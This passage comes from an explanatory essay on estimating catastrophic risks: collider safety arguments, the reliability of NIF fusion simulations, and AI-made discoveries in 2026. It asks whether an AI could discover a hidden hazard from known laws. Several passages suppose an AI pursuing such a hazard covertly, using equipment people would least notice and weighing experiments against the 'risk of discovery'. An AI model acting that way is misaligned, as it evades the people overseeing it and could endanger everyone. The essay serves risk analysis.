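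| Collisions on the Moon | Highest chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out. Requiring natural collisions to resemble the planned experiment more closely leaves fewer of them to count, which makes the Moon's survival weaker evidence of safety. Jaffe and colleagues relied on the first row because they thought that iron was similar enough to gold and that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies. Both reasons come from theory, so the evidence from the Moon also depends on theory.

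Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to avoid the problem of speed in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. Two cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space and leave a slow product, which a newly forming star could sweep up. A dangerous strangelet would then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, which limits the chance of a disaster at RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth and still decay during the millions of years before a star formed. Dar and his colleagues conceded that somebody could always invent a special hypothesis to defeat any such argument. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined ways around the limits and noted that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

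### Could the Earth just have been lucky?

Another weakness in the argument went unnoticed until RHIC had been running for about five years. People can observe only a history in which they survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explains that we could not find traces of a past catastrophe large enough to have prevented our existence, although we could expect one that large in the future. Even if most planets like ours were destroyed within a few thousand years, any remaining observers would live on a planet that had escaped.

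Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, answer this partly by looking at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets of the solar system have not turned into black holes or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and many stars are even older. The white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's later argument are also useful because their destruction would have left us alive.

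This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light. Nobody could see it destroy a distant star before it arrived. Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age instead. Suppose vacuum decay destroys regions of space at a constant rate, with an average survival time τ. A region's chance of lasting until time t after the Big Bang is then

e^(−t/τ)

The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as to last 9.1 billion, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom use estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. They then assume that such events occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as accelerators cause them, and put the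 risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputed both steps. He argued that a catastrophe that can strike only after a planet forms doesn't make late-forming planets rarer than early ones, so the Earth's age can't show how likely such a catastrophe is. He also pointed out that the factor of a thousand falls to ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. His first objection is right about asteroids and strangelets, but it matters less for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later in the destroyed region. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay. His second objection still applies to the figure of 10⁻¹².

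### When the safety argument is wrong

A tiny calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety review normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

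P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The second term is a thousand times larger than the first, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

An argument can be flawed in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The interstellar strangelet argument takes about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, which is far higher than the risk it was meant to bound.

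They also applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, the risk of killing all 6.5 billion people then alive had to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They knew of no substantive argument for a figure that low, and wanted further analysis by people from outside physics as well as within it. (Four of the five authors of the 2008 review worked at CERN.)

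The estimate then depends on P(X|not A), the term people know least about. Ord and colleagues are right that nobody can assume it is negligible, but there are good reasons to think it was small for the LHC. An error in the white dwarf calculation would not make black holes stable or create extra dimensions. Jaffe and colleagues likewise remarked that showing that a cosmic-ray limit fails does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. Their own safety review supports both sides, because these four expert physicists made a large numerical error in its black hole ratio, but the error did not affect the conclusion.

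The formula also applies to an AI that believes it has found a hazard. Suppose its argument has 30 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, and concludes that the hazard is 99 per cent certain to exist. The argument has a 74 per cent chance of being sound. If hazards predicted by flawed arguments almost never exist, the probability that this one exists is about 73 per cent. An independent check by a different method would help, but a second copy of the same AI might repeat the mistake.

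### Arrangements that nature does not make

An AI could rule out many imaginary hazards with little effort by checking each proposed effect against published records of planets and stars. It could drop any effect that cosmic rays would already have triggered often enough for people to notice. This would eliminate most proposed disasters that start with a single energetic collision.

The remaining candidates depend on arrangements that rarely or never occur in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Neutrons had been hitting uranium for billions of years without causing a nuclear explosion, because kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 do not collect into a ball naturally. Arguments from the Earth's long survival don't cover CFCs or mirror bacteria either. Some of Bostrom's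 hidden risks, in which an ordinary-looking technology turns out to be disastrous, could be of this kind.

An AI could plausibly find such arrangements by theory, because known laws apply to combinations that nobody has assembled, and people have examined only a few of them. For example, an AI that found a reliable way to calculate the behaviour of dense quark matter might settle, without an accelerator, whether strange matter is stable. It could first test the method against published measurements of neutron stars and particle collisions.

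The history of the black hole argument, however, suggests that theory alone would not be enough. An AI in 1999 could have written down theories with extra dimensions, but could not have known whether any of them was true. Jaffe and colleagues warned that no limit on risk is possible if someone allows "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and an AI searching for hazards would have the same difficulty. Astronomical records could rule out some of its theories, but not those about conditions that never occur in nature.

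Whether a hidden project would need a large machine depends on what makes the arrangement unusual. If it is unusual because of its energy, the machine would be too large to build unnoticed. Cosmic rays already produce collisions above 100,000 GeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. A ring with magnets as strong as the LHC's would have to be about 190 kilometres around to reach that energy, and it would still only repeat what happens in nature.

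Physicists can create other unusual conditions in a single room. They use lasers and magnets to cool gases to within a millionth of a degree of absolute zero, while the coldest known natural place is about one degree above it. No accepted theory predicts any danger from this, and laboratories have done it for decades without harm. But it shows that an experiment can go beyond anything known in nature and still look like ordinary research.

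Small experiments are less likely than colliders to reveal an unknown law, because physicists have tested matter very thoroughly at everyday energies. If a small apparatus could cause a catastrophe, the most likely reason is that known laws have a consequence nobody has computed. An AI would have its best chance of finding this kind of hazard by theory, and the equipment would be the hardest for people to notice.

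## Fusion at the National Ignition Facility: how well simulation predicts a new regime

If an AI's best chance of finding a hidden hazard is to compute a consequence of known laws, its success depends heavily on how reliable such computations are. Work at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has been an unintended test of this. Its physicists wanted a pellet of hydrogen to release more fusion energy than the laser delivered to it. They knew the relevant laws and had some of the world's best simulation codes, some of its largest computers, and decades of data from smaller lasers. Their simulations indicated that a campaign ending in 2012 would probably succeed, but they did not reach their goal until December 2022.

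### What ignition means

NIF fires 192 laser beams for about ten billionths of a second into a hohlraum, a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The hot cylinder gives off X-rays, which heat a capsule roughly two millimetres across that holds a layer of frozen deuterium and tritium. The capsule's outer shell, or ablator, boils away, and the escaping material pushes the rest inwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket.

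Fusion starts in a hot spot at the centre. Each reaction produces a neutron, which mostly escapes, and an alpha particle, which can stop in the fuel and heat it. Hotter fuel fuses faster. The fuel ignites if this heating outruns the losses before the pellet flies apart. NIF's physicists judge success by a simpler definition from the National Academy of Sciences, which is that fusion must release more energy than the laser delivers to the target. (The laser system itself uses far more electricity than that.)

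Self-heating makes the result very sensitive to small errors. As a rough picture, suppose that each joule of fusion energy heats the fuel enough to produce another f joules. One initial joule then leads to a total of

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

If f is 0.8, the total is 5 joules, and if f is 0.9, it is 10. An error of about 12 per cent in f therefore doubles the total. At f = 1 the sum has no limit, but in a real capsule the burning stops when the fuel flies apart.

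The implosion is also hard to simulate. If someone turns a full glass of water upside down, air pressure can hold the water up, but the water falls out anyway because ripples on its surface grow. The same instability appears when hot, thin gas pushes on a dense shell. Ripples in the shell grow into spikes, and shell material mixes with the fuel and cools it. The shell and fuel also pass through pressures at which few people have measured how materials behave.

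### The campaign that fell short

*The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a talk from before the ignition experiments began, explains why Livermore's physicists expected them to work. More than three decades of experiments on other lasers had given them confidence in their codes, which they believed could describe the target's behaviour from first principles. They also had results from Halite/Centurion, a programme that used nuclear explosives. They were less able to predict how laser light interacts with the hot gas in the hohlraum, which they modelled with separate codes that were only "now becoming predictive".

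Theory and computer models indicated that laser pulses of 1.8 megajoules (MJ) should ignite the fuel, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*. The laser exceeded its specifications. But Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012) reported that the campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without reaching ignition or an intermediate milestone. By then the team had fired nearly three dozen shots with frozen fuel, according to *Modeling Ignition Experiments and the Role of Mix*.

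Ten outside experts had reviewed the campaign that May. Crandall (2012) summarises their opinions for the US Department of Energy in *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign*. They praised the laser, the targets and the instruments, and blamed the codes, which had predicted that the designs would ignite or at least show substantial heating by alpha particles. The team's score, which combined neutron yield and fuel compression, had reached only 0.1, where 1 stood for a yield of a megajoule. The fuel's density, measured along a line through it, had reached 85 per cent of the requirement, but the pressure was only a third to a half of what ignition needed. The reviewers concluded that the codes were "of limited utility in choosing the next set of experiments to perform".

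More detailed modelling did not at first close the gap between simulation and experiment. In *A high-resolution integrated model of the National Ignition Campaign cryogenic layered experiments*, the measured yields were 15 to 40 per cent of the calculated ones, and the pressure was about three times lower than calculated.

### What the instruments revealed

One of the reviewers' three main suspected causes was the strength of the X-rays that reached the capsule. To make their simulations match the capsule's measured motion, the physicists had to apply a correction of up to 60 per cent, which varied during the pulse and had no theoretical justification. Shortly before the review, they adopted a better equation of state for the ablator, the capsule's outer shell, and the correction shrank to about 20 per cent. Much of the apparent error in the X-rays had come from mistakes in modelling how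 the shell responds to pressure.

Another suspected cause was shell material mixing into the fuel. The designers had assumed that mixing would become a problem only when the ablator had boiled down to 0.28 milligrams, but it started at 0.40 milligrams. The neutron yield fell sharply when the shell moved faster than 300 kilometres a second, and the design speed was 370. The team had placed traces of germanium and copper in the shell, and X-rays from these elements showed that shell material was reaching the hot fuel. Ripples on the shell's outer surface probably caused the mixing.

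Neutron detectors around the target chamber also suggested that the compressed fuel was lopsided, with more of it at the poles.

Osolin (2015) reports in *New NIF Implosion Models Reduce Discrepancies* that Livermore physicists greatly narrowed the gap between simulation and experiment by adding the newly identified effects to their codes. In *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) reproduce a later analysis by Clark and colleagues of a shot from March 2012. The analysis starts with a perfect implosion and adds the imperfections, including those caused by the "tent", a very thin membrane that holds the capsule in place.

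| Version of the shot | Neutrons | Share of the ideal yield |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, perfect sphere | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 100% |
| Simulation, uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 12% |
| Simulation, tent only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 7% |
| Simulation, all imperfections, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3% |
| Simulation, all imperfections, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8% |
| Measurement | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3% |

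The measured neutrons correspond to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy, from a laser pulse of over a megajoule.

Simulated separately, the uneven X-rays cut the yield by a factor of 8, the tent by a factor of 15 and the capsule's rough surface by a factor of 5. Multiplying these gives 600, but the same kind of simulation shows the imperfections together cutting the yield by a factor of only 30, because each one does less damage to a hot spot that the others have already degraded. Which imperfection matters most can also change. In a 2013 shot with a different laser pulse, the uneven X-rays cut the yield by a factor of 20 and the tent by a factor of only 5.

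The last simulation in the table comes within about 40 per cent of the measurement, which is impressive given how far off earlier simulations were. But Clark and his colleagues already knew the result, and they had learned from several years of shots which imperfections to include. The match is therefore little evidence of how well the same codes would have predicted the result in advance.

### How ignition came

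Kustowski and colleagues trace the improvement through a series of design changes. A different laser pulse made the implosion more stable, and by 2013 alpha particles were noticeably heating the fuel. The team replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and later made them larger. On 8 August 2021 a shot produced 1.35 MJ, about 70 per cent of the laser energy. Attempts to repeat it with the same design showed that the yield was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and laser pulses.

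For the next design, the team raised the laser energy from 1.9 to 2.05 MJ. Using simulations with HYDRA, a Livermore code, lead designer Annie Kritcher found that a thicker ablator would use that energy better and limit contamination. On 5 December 2022 the new design released 3.15 MJ, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL). The laser energy had risen by 8 per cent and the fusion energy had more than doubled. This time the simulations were a good guide, but the prediction was much easier than in 2009, because the new design differed only slightly from one that the team had fired several times.

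In 2026, John Lindl, one of the programme's senior physicists, and many colleagues reviewed the whole period. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), they credit better models and three-dimensional simulations, but also better instruments and capsules and a more powerful laser.

Yields have continued to rise, reaching 5.2 MJ in 2024 and a record 8.6 MJ in April 2025, from 2.08 MJ of laser energy. The record came from a change based on simulations. Diamond capsules contain a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from the most penetrating X-rays. The tungsten used to sit in a layer with sharp edges, which encouraged instabilities in simulations. The team made the concentration rise and fall gradually instead, and got up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as in the closest comparable shot, according to a Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили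 выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

Even so, Brunton's *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026) reports that two shots with this kind of capsule and almost the same laser energy produced 5.0 and 8.6 MJ. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) reports that a team led by Los Alamos got 2.4 MJ in June 2025 from a hohlraum with windows in its side. LLNL (2026) still listed 8.6 MJ as the record in March 2026. By then, damage to the optics had forced NIF to limit the laser temporarily to 1.9 MJ. Brunton, who directs the facility, expects that a laser upgrade to 2.6 MJ, if funded, will begin operating in 2032 and produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy.

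### The forecast before the shot

A few days before the December 2022 shot, a Livermore team told the laboratory's leaders that it had about a 50 per cent chance of igniting. LLNL's account gives the figure the leaders saw as "just a shade over 50%", and Kustowski and colleagues give 48 per cent. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article on the forecast, gives a probability above 70 per cent in its abstract. The higher figure was not available before the shot. It came from later changes to the physics in the model, as Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, explained in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*.

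The forecast combined simulations with data from real shots. Kustowski and colleagues describe the method:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the amount of mixing and the unevenness of the X-rays.
2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulations. The next step needed about a million runs, far too many for the original code.
3. For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, they searched for the inputs that reproduced the measured yield, temperature, shape and other results.
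4. The spread of those inputs showed how much conditions varied from shot to shot.
5. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to fit them, and applied the same spread.

Humbird calls the outcome "a distribution of things that go wrong" at NIF. Nobody could have obtained that distribution from the simulations alone, because they show what a given flaw would do but not how often it occurs.

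One success is weak evidence for such a model. Gizmodo reports that the final model gave ignition a 74 per cent chance, and the success favours that forecast over one of 50 per cent by a Bayes factor of only about 1.5. Humbird herself said that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. The yield is somewhat better evidence, because the team had projected two to three times the 2021 record and the shot produced 2.3 times. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same design also agreed with the forecast. The forecasts still varied between versions of the model, with one giving the August 2021 design a 17 per cent chance of ignition and another 7 per cent.

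### Why nobody can simulate everything exactly

The NIF codes approximate the known laws, and so would any code that an AI wrote. An exact calculation is usually impossible because of the number of particles. Quantum mechanics describes a group of electrons by a wave function, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all of them together. An iron atom has 26 electrons, and each needs three coordinates, which makes 78 coordinates. With only ten possible values for each coordinate, the wave function has

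10⁷⁸ values

Many of these repeat because electrons are identical, but about 10⁵¹ would remain. The largest supercomputers can hold around 10¹⁵ numbers in memory. Each additional electron adds three coordinates and multiplies the original total by a thousand, so faster computers hardly help. A large enough quantum computer might avoid much of this storage.

Small errors can also grow exponentially. If an error in a forecast doubles every minute, it grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes, so forecasting ten minutes further ahead requires starting measurements about a thousand times as accurate. Ripples on a capsule grow in a similar way at first. To use invented figures, a bump of 20 nanometres that doubled ten times would grow to about 20 micrometres, a large part of the shell's thickness. To predict one particular implosion, a physicist would need to know the bumps on that capsule. Predicting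 the range of outcomes for many similar capsules is often much easier, which is why the Livermore team forecast a probability.

Physicists use approximations to avoid much of the computation that exact quantum calculations require. One of the most successful, density functional theory, replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. In common versions, computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so ten times as many electrons take about a thousand times as long. Nobody knows the exact form of one term in the equations, so researchers use approximate forms, which they trust mostly because they give good answers for substances that somebody has measured.

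The NIF codes simplify further by treating the hot material as a fluid divided into small cells and using tables to look up how it resists compression and how much X-ray energy it absorbs. Humbird told Gizmodo that such codes leave things out so that a computer can finish the calculation.

An approximation that works under tested conditions may fail under new ones. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, and a hundred careful measurements with small weights will confirm this without revealing the weight at which the rule fails. The tables in the fusion codes have the same weakness. Brunton says that experimental data for checking models of X-ray absorption are "very sparse", and NIF is now testing unexpected results from another machine, called Z, with measurements on iron among others. Researchers can sometimes check an approximation by comparing it with a more exact calculation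 for a few atoms. An AI could make many such comparisons without a laboratory, but a small sample may not behave like the whole capsule.

### Better codes without any shots

Suppose that an AI in 2009 had the published literature, far better codes than Livermore's and unlimited access to ordinary supercomputers, but could not fire the laser. It could have removed some of the errors in the designers' predictions. Simulating the March 2012 shot in three dimensions instead of two cut its predicted yield almost in half, and this needed only more computing. The tent and the sharp edges of the tungsten layer were known parts of the target, so a fine enough simulation could have shown how much damage they did. But the AI would still have had to decide that the tent, an extremely thin membrane, was worth including.

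Other errors were harder to remove. The interaction between laser light and hot gas follows known laws, but it involves so many particles that in practice researchers have to measure the result. Better quantum calculations might have corrected part of the error in the ablator's predicted response to pressure. No computation could have revealed how smooth the capsules would be or how much the laser pulses would vary, because those depended on the particular factory and laser.

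A careful AI might have recognised the uncertainty in its inputs and given a wide range of yields instead of predicting ignition. That would have been more honest than the forecasts of the time, but it would not have shown which design to build. The team needed a decade of shots to find one that worked, at a facility the field was watching. More than a thousand scientists were waiting for the result in December 2022.

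However, NIF is a demanding test of simulation because its laser has barely enough energy to ignite a capsule. Hydrogen bombs have far more energy than ignition requires, so the designers of Castle Bravo could badly misjudge its yield and still get an enormous explosion. A fairly crude simulation might be enough to confirm a hazard with a margin that wide, but an AI would probably need experiments if the margin were as narrow as NIF's.

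## What AI systems have found without new experiments

The codes at NIF calculate what happens to one kind of fuel capsule, but general-purpose AI systems can work on almost any subject. By late 2026 these systems had a substantial record of discoveries. The record is strongest in mathematics and theoretical physics, where an answer can follow entirely from what people already know. It is weaker the more a question depends on facts that nobody has recorded.

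### A formula for gluons

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a new formula describing gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of each outcome of a collision from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Every gluon has either plus or minus helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. According to a standard textbook argument, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus.

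Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found that this argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, which they call half-collinear. The human authors calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons. Their expressions have one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six.

The model, GPT-5.2 Pro, simplified these expressions for the case in which one minus gluon decays into plus gluons. It found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. For n gluons, the amplitude is a product of n − 2 simple factors and always equals 1, −1 or 0. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that a second system then reasoned for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. Harvard University (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week working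 through the solution by hand and writing it up.

This was an uncomputed consequence of laws that had been known for decades. A respected argument had discouraged people from looking for it, much as Gamow's barrier calculation discouraged physicists from expecting fission. An AI that systematically rechecked such arguments might find other exceptions.

The half-collinear exception has no direct physical effect, though, because real gluons cannot line up in this way. The alignment requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a mathematical setting called Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) still derives that these amplitudes generally vanish, and notes this exception.

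People also did much of the work, choosing the problem and working out the first cases. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist who was not an author, told OpenAI that he had long suspected computers could automate the search for simple formulas. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls the result genuinely new but questions how far the method generalises. The method did extend at least one step further. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes a similar result, from March, for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

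### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it attempted.

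OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error and the other two depended on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others. A wrong assumption can similarly ruin several designs for a device if they share it.

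Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs that no computer has checked contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it to him.

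Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't learn which kinds of problem are beyond it. OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, but it did not publish the prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

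Several mathematicians suspect that the model invented some of the questions itself, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model's ability to invent questions matters more for hidden hazards than any one of the theorems, because anyone searching for a hazard must first think of the right question.

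This sort of work leaves hardly any visible trace. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the company's prices.

### When the proof is right and the world is different

A Lean check guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. People still have to decide whether the conclusion is the one they wanted and whether the assumptions describe the real world.

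In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and check it. The proof shows that the equations sometimes "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American notes that this is impossible in nature.

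The equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth, but real water consists of molecules, so the equations stop applying before the speed becomes infinite. An AI searching for hazards might overlook this and mistake such a result for a way to concentrate enormous energy in a drop of water. Katharine Way made the opposite mistake in 1938, when her model broke down and she took this as a flaw in the model rather than a sign of fission. Checking a proof in Lean does not show whether a breakdown comes from a new effect or a bad model.

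According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean code, differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four forces of nature. "Existence" means the theory is mathematically consistent without simplifying approximations. The proof is 1,147 pages long and comes with about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists who assessed it were satisfied on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the long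 written version.

In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the five physicists report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The physicists wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof. They released the rest of OpenAI's material without endorsing it.

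Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks the result falls well short of what OpenAI claimed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that this kind of existence proof doesn't solve the official problem unless it also establishes further properties, such as a mass gap (a lightest particle with a mass above zero). In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he rejects OpenAI's claim to have completed the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field. His first objection is about what should count as solving the prize problem, so the proof could still be valid for a narrower result.

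Either way, nobody learned of a new physical effect. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments. In the same *Economist* article, republished by Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, calls the proof a very important milestone but thinks it unlikely to change how physicists work. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. An AI can supply the missing labour when a promising method exists but few people have the patience to carry it through.

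Witten thinks the mass gap is much harder because there is no such earlier work to build on. In Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist in Johannesburg, says the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target and clear criteria, whereas a theory of quantum gravity would require someone to choose the right physical principles. His colleague Kevin Goldstein expects the best theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but still sees the lack of experiments as the biggest obstacle to quantum gravity.

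### Designs that work on paper

AI systems can also design apparatus from known laws. Mario Krenn's research group uses algorithms to search for physics experiments that people have missed, and laboratories have built many of the designs. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a search for better detectors of gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars produce. The system found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the ones hundreds of people had developed over 20 to 30 years.

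Krenn and his colleagues could check the calculations by hand and with separate software, but after half a year of study they still could not explain why the designs worked. A machine can therefore carry out design, the third of the four steps from idea to weapon, when the physical laws are as well known as those of optics. The designs remain theoretical until somebody builds one, and existing detectors have arms several kilometres long.

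If experts can't see why a harmless machine works, as in this case, they might also fail to recognise a dangerous design by reading it.

Krenn and Champion raise ten questions that they think philosophers should help to answer before machines do science by themselves. The first concerns an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle experiment and chemical reaction, and the function of every protein. They say that scientists with this oracle would still lack understanding. Someone who only wanted to cause harm could do without that understanding. They could use the oracle to check each suspected hazard without a laboratory, although they would still have to think of what to ask.

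The next six questions are about whether researchers can turn motivation, curiosity, surprise, interest, creativity and novelty into quantities that a computer can maximise. Surprise already has a useful definition. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves a set of beliefs:

surprise = Σ p(new) × log₂( p(new) / p(old) )

where the sum runs over the rival theories. In the invented example of the hot gas, the thousand old experiments that fit both theories equally well have a surprise of zero. The one measurement that raised the runaway theory from 1 to 48 per cent has a surprise of about 2.2 bits. An AI could use this formula to decide which neglected set of data to read first, or which single experiment would be worth the risk of discovery.

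The last three questions cover how machines could teach people what they have found, whether they could improve the rules of science, and what people should do once machines do the research. Under the last, Krenn and Champion ask how to check discoveries that nobody understands and how to reduce the risk of a catastrophic one, such as a bioweapon that is easy to reproduce or an algorithm that breaks modern encryption. The algorithm would need no laboratory. OpenAI's October results included a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. This suggests that computation alone can overturn beliefs about what computers can do, though the result is not a method for breaking codes.

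They also warn that artificial scientists may have blind spots, areas they never explore because of how people built them. An AI could therefore miss a hazard even if every fact it needed had been published.

### Learning from an archive

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold often predicts in minutes a structure that used to take months of laboratory work to find, so it seems to replace measurement with reasoning.

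AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from existing data rather than deriving them from the laws of physics. It was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had measured since the 1970s and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and on large collections of genetic sequences. It needed hardly any new data because other people had already spent half a century collecting it. AlphaFold also works best on proteins that resemble those in the archive. The archive holds few mirror-image proteins, for example, so AlphaFold is a poor guide to mirror bacteria.

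In 2020, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins in a contest called CASP about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. The contest is held every two years and uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

Researchers have tried similar tests with language models. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects. It did at least as well on the unpublished experiments as on the published ones, so simple memory can't explain its success. The same year Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave models pairs of neuroscience abstracts, one real and one with altered findings. The models picked the real one about 81 per cent of the time, while human experts did so 63 per cent of the time.

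These successes show that a system can often predict the result of an experiment it has never seen. However, the record already held thousands of experiments similar to each one. The Livermore forecast of fusion ignition was also correct, but it relied on earlier shots with almost the same design. None of these tests covered conditions that nobody has created, where a hidden hazard would most likely be.

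### Twenty-two invented worlds

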